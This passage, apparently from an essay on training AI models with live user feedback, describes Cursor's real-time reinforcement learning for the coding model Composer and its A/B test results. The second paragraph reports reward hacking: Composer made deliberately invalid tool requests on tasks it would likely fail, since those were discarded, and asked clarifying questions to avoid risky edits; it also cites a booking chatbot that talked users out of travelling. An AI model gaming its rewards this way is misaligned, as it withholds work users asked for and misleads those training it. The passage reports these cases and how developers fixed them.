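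*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, checks for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Programmers react to nearly current behaviour, and their reactions soon change what they and others see. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%.

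Composer exploited its rewards too. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it avoided a bad score. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Like the booking chatbot that talked people out of travelling, it was avoiding situations that led to bad feedback. Cursor began counting invalid requests as failures, and changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits.

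The developers argue that users with work to do are hard to fool, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This is more convincing for code than for personal advice, because programmers often find out quickly when code doesn't work, though they may keep code with a security flaw for years without knowing it. Engagement is an even weaker sign of benefit. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports sustained increases in engagement over 15 versions of a conversational model, eight of them after launch, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

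Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because people will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single change.
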